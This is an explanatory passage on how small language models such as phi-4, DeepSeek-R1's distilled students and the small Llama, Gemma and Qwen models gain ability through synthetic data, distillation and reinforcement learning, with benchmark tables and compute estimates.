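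These methods help explain how a student can overtake its teacher. The most common of several answers is usually more reliable than a single answer, automatic tests can remove faulty code, and an answer key can show which choices lead to a correct answer. The extra information comes from repeated attempts and checking, so it doesn't require a model larger than GPT-4o. "Beyond distillation" fairly describes the results on these two benchmarks, though the team depended on GPT-4o throughout.

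PhiBench suggests that phi-4's lead is narrow in scope. The phi-4 team wrote the benchmark's questions, made sure they were not in the pre-training data, and included tasks such as debugging code and finding errors in proofs. The team also used PhiBench to choose data mixtures and training settings, which should have favored phi-4. Yet phi-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o and slightly lower than the cheaper GPT-4o mini, which scored 58.7.

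### The November 2024 mathematics contests

After the dispute over phi-1.5, Microsoft needed to show that phi-4 had not been trained on the test questions. The team removed training text that shared runs of words with a benchmark, but acknowledged that this doesn't catch every rephrased question.

The team's strongest answer was to test phi-4 on the November 2024 AMC-10 and AMC-12 papers, which came out after they had gathered all of its training data. Over 150,000 students take these American school contests each year as a first step toward the Mathematical Olympiad. There were four papers of 25 multiple-choice questions, with 78 different questions in all. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so the maximum on each paper is 150.

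phi-4 averaged 91.8 points, as McKay, in *Phi-4*, reports, compared with 89.8 for Google's much larger Gemini Pro 1.5. The score is not a percentage: it is 61% of the available points. The lead of 2 points is worth a third of one question per paper, so the comparison shows rough equality more than superiority.

The team had little chance to tune phi-4 to this test. They fixed its post-training settings before running the test, and although they tried three final candidates, all three scored above 89 and the team chose between them on other grounds. A model that had only memorized old benchmark questions would not have done this well. But contest problems follow familiar patterns, and phi-4 had trained on a huge number of earlier ones. The result shows that phi-4 can solve new problems of a kind it has practiced, but it doesn't show that phi-4 can reason about unfamiliar ones.

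Compute at answering time also made a large difference. QwQ, which has more than twice phi-4's parameters and writes long reasoning traces, averaged 124.5 points and used four times as many tokens as phi-4.

### How much of the SimpleQA score is caution

SimpleQA consists mostly of questions about obscure facts from Wikipedia, such as the size of one candidate's majority in a 1906 by-election. phi-4 scores 3.0, lower than phi-3 and far below GPT-4o's 39.4. Abdin and colleagues say the score is misleading because they taught phi-4 to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

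Without specific training, phi-4 almost never declined a question it couldn't answer. When asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player in the world, it would make up a plausible answer. The team therefore ran it several times on trivia questions and trained it to answer the ones it usually got right. They also trained it to decline the ones it usually got wrong, as well as impossible questions generated by GPT-4o.

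SimpleQA's scoring gives little credit for this. If c is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and a is the share it attempts, the score, known as F1, is

F1 = 2c / (1 + a).

In an example from the report's appendix, a model attempts every question and gets 6% right, for a score of 6. After training, it declines 94% of the questions and gets half of the remaining 6% right. Its score falls slightly below 6, even though most users would prefer the trained model, which gives wrong answers to only 3% of the questions instead of 94%.

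But caution can't account for most of the gap. Since a can't exceed 1 or be less than c, a score of 3.0 means phi-4 answered between about 1.5% and 3% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o's score means it answered at least 24% correctly. According to the appendix, small models like phi-4 can get only 5 to 10% right. Even if phi-4 had guessed at every question and got 10% right, its score would have risen by only 7 points, leaving a gap of 29. The team writes that phi-4's size fundamentally limits it here, and that it sometimes invents a biography when asked about a plausible but made-up name.

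### A model trained on no ordinary web pages

A model can lack facts because of its training data as well as its size. In an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one ingredient to measure its effect, the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text, repeating each source more than 20 times. They trained another on equal shares of synthetic text and rewritten web pages. The table shows how each compared with phi-3-medium, the 14-billion-parameter version of phi-3, which was trained on both web and synthetic text. The last column shows phi-4 after the main stage of pre-training.

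| Benchmark | Synthetic text only | Synthetic text and rewritten web pages | phi-4's full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 | +7.8 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 | +8.9 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 | −0.7 |

Compared with phi-3, the model trained without web pages, original or rewritten, gained 12.1 points in programming and lost 14.8 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Adding rewritten pages halved the trivia loss, and phi-4's full mixture nearly removed it. All these models are about the same size, so the losses must come mainly from the training text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing web pages, because the synthetic data included sources that phi-3 never had. Those sources may explain some of the gains in programming and mathematics, but they make the fall in trivia more striking.

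A likely explanation is that skills recur in text more often than many facts do. The steps for solving an equation turn up in thousands of exercises, so a model can learn them from any good collection. The result of a particular election may be on only a few pages, and a synthetic exercise will include it only if its seed did. A model can probably learn facts that textbooks repeat in much the same way as skills, which would explain why phi-4 does nearly as well as GPT-4o on MMLU and better on GPQA, although both tests require knowledge.

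The developers had to compromise between reasoning and factual knowledge. In shorter trial runs, a mixture with more ordinary web text scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than the final mixture, but 4.3 points lower on HumanEval and no higher on average. Between phi-3 and phi-4, better data and training raised the MATH score from 44.6% to 80.4% with no increase in parameters, while knowledge of trivia stayed about the same.

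The SimpleQA results of other models suggest that size and training text both affect how many facts a model stores. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the score rises from 5.4 at 14 billion parameters to 10.2 at 72 billion. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scores 20.9, about twice as much as the Qwen model of nearly the same size. Better text can evidently put more facts into a model, though each parameter can store only a limited amount.

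### Reasoning traces from o3-mini

phi-4's weakness at following instructions turned out to have little to do with its size. Microsoft's next step was to teach the same model to write long reasoning traces. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, describe how they collected over 1.4 million prompts, chosen to lie at the edge of phi-4's abilities, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write the reasoning and the answers. Fine-tuning on this data took 16 billion tokens, or about 1.3 × 10^21 operations, less than a fifth of 1% of phi-4's pre-training compute. The result was Phi-4-reasoning. A second version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, then went through a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers.

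On AIME 2025, a 30-problem contest that appeared after the team finalized its training data, Phi-4-reasoning scored 63.1% and the plus version 78.0%. DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, scored 70.4%, and o3-mini, at its highest effort setting, scored 82.5%. Scores from single runs on so few problems vary widely, so the team averaged 50 runs for its own models. On Omni-MATH, which has over 4,000 olympiad-level problems, the plus version scored 81.9% and o3-mini 74.6%, so a 14-billion-parameter student had again passed its teacher in mathematics. The new models also improved by 30 to 60 points on planning and route-finding puzzles that their training had not targeted.

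Phi-4-reasoning's gains still depended on a stronger model, o3-mini, and on extra compute when answering. Training phi-4 on traces that o3-mini wrote at high effort improved it more than training it on medium-effort traces, but also made its answers longer.

Tests outside mathematics show which of phi-4's gaps this training could close. One test, KITAB, asks for lists of books, such as everything a given author published between two dates. It measures precision, the share of listed books that are correct, and recall, the share of correct books that the model lists. The researchers ran it with and without giving the model text that contained the relevant information.

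| Test | phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62.3 | 84.9 | 81.8 | 91.5 |
| PhiBench (later version) | 58.2 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 78.0 |
| KITAB from memory, precision | 19.3 | 27.6 | 53.7 | 37.9 |
| KITAB from memory, recall | 8.2 | 6.3 | 20.3 | 4.2 |
| KITAB with text, precision | 88.5 | 93.6 | 84.7 | 94.0 |
| KITAB with text, recall | 68.1 | 75.4 | 69.2 | 76.1 |

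The model overtook GPT-4o on IFEval and PhiBench, where phi-4 had trailed badly. It also beat GPT-4o on KITAB when given the text. Without the text, its precision was about half of GPT-4o's and its recall less than a third. Abdin and colleagues suggest that the models' much smaller size may be the reason. Recall is weaker evidence for this than precision, because phi-4's recall fell when it was trained to reason, even though its size stayed the same, and o3-mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, had even lower recall.

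A smaller model in the series benefited from similar training. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports that reasoning training raised the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini's score on AIME from 10.0% to 50.0%. Microsoft later released Phi-4-mini-reasoning, whose training also started with traces distilled from other models, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

In March 2026 Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which also accepts images. Microsoft made it by training Phi-4-reasoning further on about 200 billion tokens of text and images. VentureBeat's *Microsoft built Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B to know when to think* highlights that this is one-fifth as much data as its competitors used, but the figure excludes the 10 trillion tokens used to train phi-4, the model underlying Phi-4-reasoning.

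Microsoft has also begun to replace Phi models with even smaller ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct replaced Phi-4-mini in Microsoft's Edge browser in November. Microsoft describes the models as comparable on everyday web tasks such as summarizing, where the page supplies most of the facts.

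## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

Phi-4-reasoning was trained on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A few months earlier, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller models trained on its reasoning traces. These had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME contest, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) call it remarkable that a 1.5-billion-parameter model outperforms the best closed-source models, but they compared it only with models that don't write long reasoning traces. OpenAI's o1, which does, scored 79.2%.

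### From one large model to six small ones

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. It pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion).

The team then applied reinforcement learning with checkable answers directly to this model. At each step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a separate reward for using the required format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

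advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. A weak model therefore learns very little from hard problems.

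This training raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, produced answers that were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct traces, had human annotators and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on them. Another round of reinforcement learning produced an intermediate version of R1.

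That intermediate version, rather than the finished R1, generated the reasoning traces for the small models. It answered each problem several times, and the team kept only the correct answers, which they identified with fixed rules or by having DeepSeek-V3 compare them with a reference answer. They also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. They then added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, many of them from the data used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3.

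The full set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Mathematics and code made up 92% of the tokens. Only 10,124 samples were science questions.

Finally, the team fine-tuned six existing models on this set in two or three passes. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students started from Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's mathematics models, and the others from general Qwen2.5 and Llama models. The students were trained only on the text of the samples, not on the teacher's word probabilities, and DeepSeek did not train them further with reinforcement learning.

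Fine-tuning the smallest student took at most 6 × 1.5 billion × 12.9 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20, operations, less than a third of phi-1's training compute. But pre-training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took over a thousand times as many operations as fine-tuning it on the traces. Every student's total development compute also includes the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, about ten times GPT-3's training compute. The students are therefore evidence against a high threshold in parameters, but not against one in total development compute.

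### Why the traces worked better than ChatGPT's answers

Earlier attempts to copy a large model had been disappointing. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters at first judged many of the answers to be as good as ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks not well represented in the training data. They had copied ChatGPT's confident style but not its factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open models would gain more from better base models than from imitation.

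DeepSeek's students had several advantages over the earlier imitators. They started from stronger base models and trained on reasoning samples already checked for correct answers. Mathematics also depends less on the factual knowledge that the imitators lacked. Perhaps most importantly, a reasoning trace shows how to reach an answer. In one of DeepSeek's samples, the model represents a sum of square roots as a path across a grid, switches to calculus, rechecks a result that looks too simple, and tests its final answer before giving it. A student can learn each of these steps from the text before it, but a short answer omits most of them.

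Some of what the distilled models copy is still style. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned on R1's traces used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" far more often than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. When they blocked the distilled model from writing these words, its performance fell but remained comparable, and it still checked its work and changed approach in other ways. The style partly reflects useful habits, unlike ChatGPT's confident tone.

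### The scores

The table compares the students' results with those of R1 and two large models that do not write long reasoning traces. GPQA Diamond is the science test on which phi-4 beat GPT-4o. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems, and the Codeforces rating estimates how a model would rank against human contestants. The "AIME, 64 votes" column gives the score when a model answers each problem 64 times and submits its most common answer.

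| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME, 64 votes | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
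| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The smallest distilled model beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but trails it by 16 points on GPQA Diamond, where it scores only about 9 points above random guessing. In programming, it has a higher Codeforces rating than GPT-4o but scores 16 points lower on LiveCodeBench, solving about half as many problems. The training data probably explains some of this pattern, since it contains a very large share of mathematics and very few science questions. It also contains plenty of code, though, so it doesn't explain the weak LiveCodeBench score.

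Scores mostly rise with size. All six distilled models trained on the same samples, so the differences must come from their size and earlier training. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds 14 points on AIME and 10 on GPQA, even though the smaller model had specialized mathematics training. Going from 14 to 32 billion adds only 3 points on each. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model does slightly worse than the 32-billion Qwen model on AIME and Codeforces, so the choice of base model can outweigh a doubling in size.

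To limit contamination, DeepSeek used mathematics problems from contests held before 2023 and removed training text that shared ten words in a row with a test question. But researchers have since found signs of contamination in the Qwen2.5 base models, which makes the distilled Qwen models' scores on older problems less reliable.

### Trading parameters for longer answers

On a set of problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

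If the 1.5-billion-parameter student writes as many tokens as R1, then at two operations per parameter per token it uses 2 × 1.5 billion × 8,793, or 2.6 × 10^13, operations per problem. A model that answers in 711 tokens could have about 19 billion parameters and use the same compute. By the same calculation, the 32-billion-parameter student uses as much compute as a model of almost 400 billion parameters that gives short answers. Each student needs much less memory than the larger model but about as much compute per problem.

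Extra compute helps only if the model can use it well. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only 4 points, to 13.4%. On the 2024 contest problems, 16 answers from GPT-4o used more tokens than one from R1, but voting among them helped little. Guo and colleagues point out that separate attempts cannot build on one another, while a model writing a single long trace can go back and correct its mistakes.

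The smallest student gained much more from voting, rising from 28.9% to 52.7%. If its answers are as long as R1's, its 64 attempts use 1.7 × 10^15 operations per problem. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, uses about 6.5 × 10^14 operations for one attempt and scores 79.8%. The student therefore uses more than twice the compute and still scores 27 points lower. At these sizes, long reasoning can replace only some of a model's parameters.

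### Training a small model without a teacher

DeepSeek-R1's distilled models show that a small model can learn to reason from a large one. The claim about total development compute depends more on whether a small model could have learned to reason without a large one.

DeepSeek tested whether reinforcement learning alone could match distillation by training Qwen2.5-32B with the kind of reinforcement learning used for R1-Zero. After more than 10,000 steps, or over 5 million attempts at problems, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled model, trained from the same base on R1's samples, scored 72.6%. It also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 on GPQA Diamond, but by less than 3 on the easier MATH-500. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is cheaper and works better for small models, while going beyond the best existing abilities may still require larger models and more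 reinforcement learning. The cost comparison holds only if the teacher model already exists.

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, they tended to repeat themselves instead of reasoning better. The method began to work only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and DeepSeek advised other researchers to use large models too.

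But another of their experiments shows that 7 billion parameters can be enough. They trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialized mathematics model, with reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps, without a teacher. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, more than twice GPT-4o's score, and 18.1% on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after Qwen2-Math's release. The team chose this model because Alibaba had released it before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out, so it could not have learned from such a model's traces. Its mathematical training probably explains its success, since a model has to solve some problems by itself before reinforcement learning can reward it. Even so, its AIME 2024 score was less than half that of the distilled student of the same size, though that student started from a newer base model.

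Other researchers soon improved on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, but distillation still produced better results. Hu and colleagues had R1 answer all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on its answers, including the 15% that were wrong. They compared the fine-tuned model with three published models trained from the same base model using only reinforcement learning.

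| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per AIME 2024 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 16.8 | 8.3 | 34.9 | 1,148 |
| Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 1,182 |
| Reinforcement learning (ORZ) | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 10,174 |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 48.7 | 7,916 |
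| Distillation from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 13,975 |

The distilled model also wrote the longest answers, so some of its lead came from using more compute when answering. It had trained on four decades of problems from the same contest, the AIME, although some of the other models had trained on old AIME problems too. Still, it is striking how much so few traces improved the model. They can't have added much mathematical knowledge, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed. The traces mainly trained it to use that knowledge in long, flexible chains of reasoning.

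Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with a smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters. After training on a teacher's answers, the model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. From there, reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the student gets a correction at every token instead of a single reward at the end. The GPU hours don't include training the teacher.

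A teacher seems to matter even more for very small models. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to solve problems using external tools. The table shows their average scores on two AIME contests, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

| Training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None of the methods below | 12.2 | 17.1 |
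| Reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 20.0 | 36.3 |
| Both, with weighted teaching | 24.2 | 43.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped the larger model but slightly lowered the smaller one's average. The best method combined reinforcement learning with distillation and gave less weight to the teacher's corrections when the student had drifted far from what the teacher would write. This drift often happened after a faulty tool call, when the teacher's corrections became unreliable. The teacher had 4 billion parameters and scored 61.6, so a useful teacher doesn't have to be very large. But Alibaba had trained that model with the help of larger Qwen3 models before Zhong and colleagues improved it.

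Lee and Liang's *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) is the best recent evidence that small models can improve without a teacher. They gave Qwen3-4B questions without answers and had it write up to eight solutions to each. The model then judged its own solutions for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. Lee and Liang repeated each check up to five times and trained the model only on solutions that passed every check. Its score rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and by 6.7 on HMMT, another mathematics contest. The 16.7-point gain in mathematics that they highlight matches the sum of these two figures, not their average. The checks were essential in programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse.

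The gains were smaller and less consistent at 0.6 billion parameters. A weaker model writes fewer correct solutions and is probably also worse at recognizing them. Qwen3-4B had already learned from larger models, so Lee and Liang removed the teacher only from the last stage of training. Their result shows that a small model can keep improving without a teacher, but not that it could have reached its starting point without one.

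### New abilities or better odds

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Pass@k can help distinguish the two. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, it solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 26%, but with 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

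Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found in model after model that reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but that the original models caught up and then did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses did not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's successful answers to 25 of the hardest solvable GSM8K problems, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Distilled models, however, could solve problems that their base models could not. The Qwen3 comparison points the same way. Reinforcement learning left the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@64 on AIME 2024 at 90.0%, while on-policy distillation raised it to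 93.3%, a difference of one problem.

In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) studied why reinforcement learning can make models worse at hard questions, using models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. When every attempt at a hard question fails, the model learns only from easier ones, which can make its rare correct answers to hard questions even rarer. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model never solved 17% of the test questions it had previously solved between one and four times in 256 attempts.

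Kim and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of learning a teacher's ways of reasoning from the effect of learning its knowledge. They trained a student on a teacher's answers, using only questions the student could already sometimes solve, and compared it with one of DeepSeek's distilled models. Both became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's model could solve meaningfully more problems. They conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's model had also trained on 800,000 samples that covered many more kinds of problem. The greater amount and variety of practice could have produced the same result.

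Reinforcement learning also does more than make a model repeat what it already does. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, which raised its test score only from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it instead on correct answers from a same-sized version trained with reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.2%, almost the same as that version's own 74.8%. Reinforcement learning had evidently improved the correct answers themselves as well as making them more frequent.

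A high pass@k is of limited use without a way to tell which answer is right. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that, across 20 model setups tested on competition mathematics, the median share of problems solved rose from 56.5% with one attempt to 82.1% with 80. The setup with the best single-attempt score, 75.6%, solved 91.7% at least once in 80 attempts, but choosing its most common answer gave only 78.3%. Choosing the answer with the highest average token probability gave 65.8%, which is below the single-attempt score. A base model that can solve a problem once in 100 attempts has some of the required ability, but most users could not benefit from it.

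### When a weaker teacher is better

DeepSeek's smallest distilled model learned a great deal from a very large teacher, but Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that small models do not always do so. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on answers to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long reasoning traces and short solutions, both written by 32-billion-parameter models. Another was between answers from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

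| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
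| Llama, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student model with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, and every larger one did better with long traces. Only students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did better with the weaker teacher, and for the largest of these the difference was less than a point. Mixing the two kinds of data helped. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 when a fifth of its samples were long traces, higher than with either kind alone.

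Part of this gap may come from how the students were tested. Li and colleagues had each model pick the most probable token at every step and cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek avoided this method of picking tokens because it made models that write long answers repeat themselves more. This setup could have lowered the scores of students trained on long traces, especially the small ones.

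The amount of data and the student's starting knowledge also matter. DeepSeek used about 100 times as many samples as Li and colleagues and started its smallest student from a specialized mathematics model. Li and colleagues found a much smaller gap between long and short answers for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model than for a general model of the same size. They suspect limited knowledge of the subject is a key cause of the gap. A small model can evidently learn from long traces, but it seems to need more preparation and more examples than a large one.

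## Small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models

DeepSeek took small models that other companies had already pre-trained and trained them further on worked solutions generated by a teacher model. Meta and Google, which make general-purpose small models for phones and laptops, use a larger model as the teacher during pre-training, so their small models learn from it across trillions of tokens of varied text.

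### Training on a teacher's probabilities

Distillation on a teacher's probabilities makes the whole list the target, instead of only the real next token. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), training minimizes this quantity at each position in the text:

loss = −Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x).

The sum runs over every possible next token x. P_T is the probability the teacher gives x, and P_S is the student's. If P_T were 1 for the real next token and 0 for all others, this would be the ordinary loss.

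Suppose the student is predicting the last word of "She poured the coffee into a mug", and only four continuations are possible. Each training step raises or lowers a token's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Push from the text | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
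| mug (the real next word) | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.80 | +0.10 |
| glass | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| piano | 0.20 | 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Ordinary training lowers the probability of "cup" more than that of "piano", although cups often hold coffee and pianos don't. The student corrects this only when "cup" appears in other sentences. The teacher's probabilities correct the student's probabilities for all four words at once, so the student can learn more from each token of text.

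### Sizes, training text and teachers

Meta released Llama 3.2 1B and 3B in September 2024. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that both began as Llama 3.1 8B. Meta pruned that network, removing parts of it in a single step, and adjusted the remaining parameters. It then trained the smaller networks on probabilities from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models to recover the performance lost in pruning.

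Google used distillation from a teacher model to train the small Gemma 2 models, but not the largest one, which has 27 billion parameters. It also used distillation for Gemma 3, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which reports that the 12-billion-parameter version was trained on 12 trillion tokens of text and images. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest generation's pre-training only as similar to Gemma 3's.

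Alibaba pre-trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and the small ones learned from larger Qwen3 models in post-training. The overview on Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.5 lists no token count or teacher model.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 6.6 × 10^22 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
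| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion | 1.7 × 10^23 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | a larger model, not named |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 | Gemma 2 27B |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10^23 | a more capable model |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion, 2.3 billion "effective" | – | – | as for Gemma 3 |
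| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | – | – | as for Gemma 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | larger Qwen3 models, in post-training |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | – | – | – |

The compute figures are 6 × N × D for the student alone. By that measure, several of these models are evidence against a high threshold in training compute as well as in parameters. Gemma 2 2B took a tenth of GPT-3's training compute and scores 52.2% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. Its predecessor, Gemma 1 2B, had no teacher in pre-training and scored 42.3%. It trained on 3 trillion tokens, which took around 4 × 10^22 operations, an eighth of GPT-3's total. Wei and colleagues had seen models clearly beat guessing on this test only at 3 × 10^23 operations or more. Google removed benchmark questions from its training text, though rephrased ones may have remained.

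The Llama models are weaker evidence on this point. After post-training, the 3B scores 63.4% on MMLU with about half of GPT-3's training compute, but it started from the weights of a model that had already taken 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Training its two teachers took about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly 40 times the 3B's own training compute and over 100 times the 1B's.

Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists another 86,000 GPU hours for running the teachers to produce their probabilities, about a tenth of the time spent training the two students. Running the 70-billion-parameter teacher over all 9 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about four times what the GPUs could do in 86,000 hours at full speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, so this teacher probably processed only part of the text.

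Meta's 3B model has 40% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B but keeps most of its ability. It scores 77.7% on GSM8K, against 84.5% for the 8B, and 67.0% on a test of using software tools, against 67.1%. The 1B model scores far lower, with 44.4% on GSM8K and 25.7% on the tool test.

### The same model with and without a teacher

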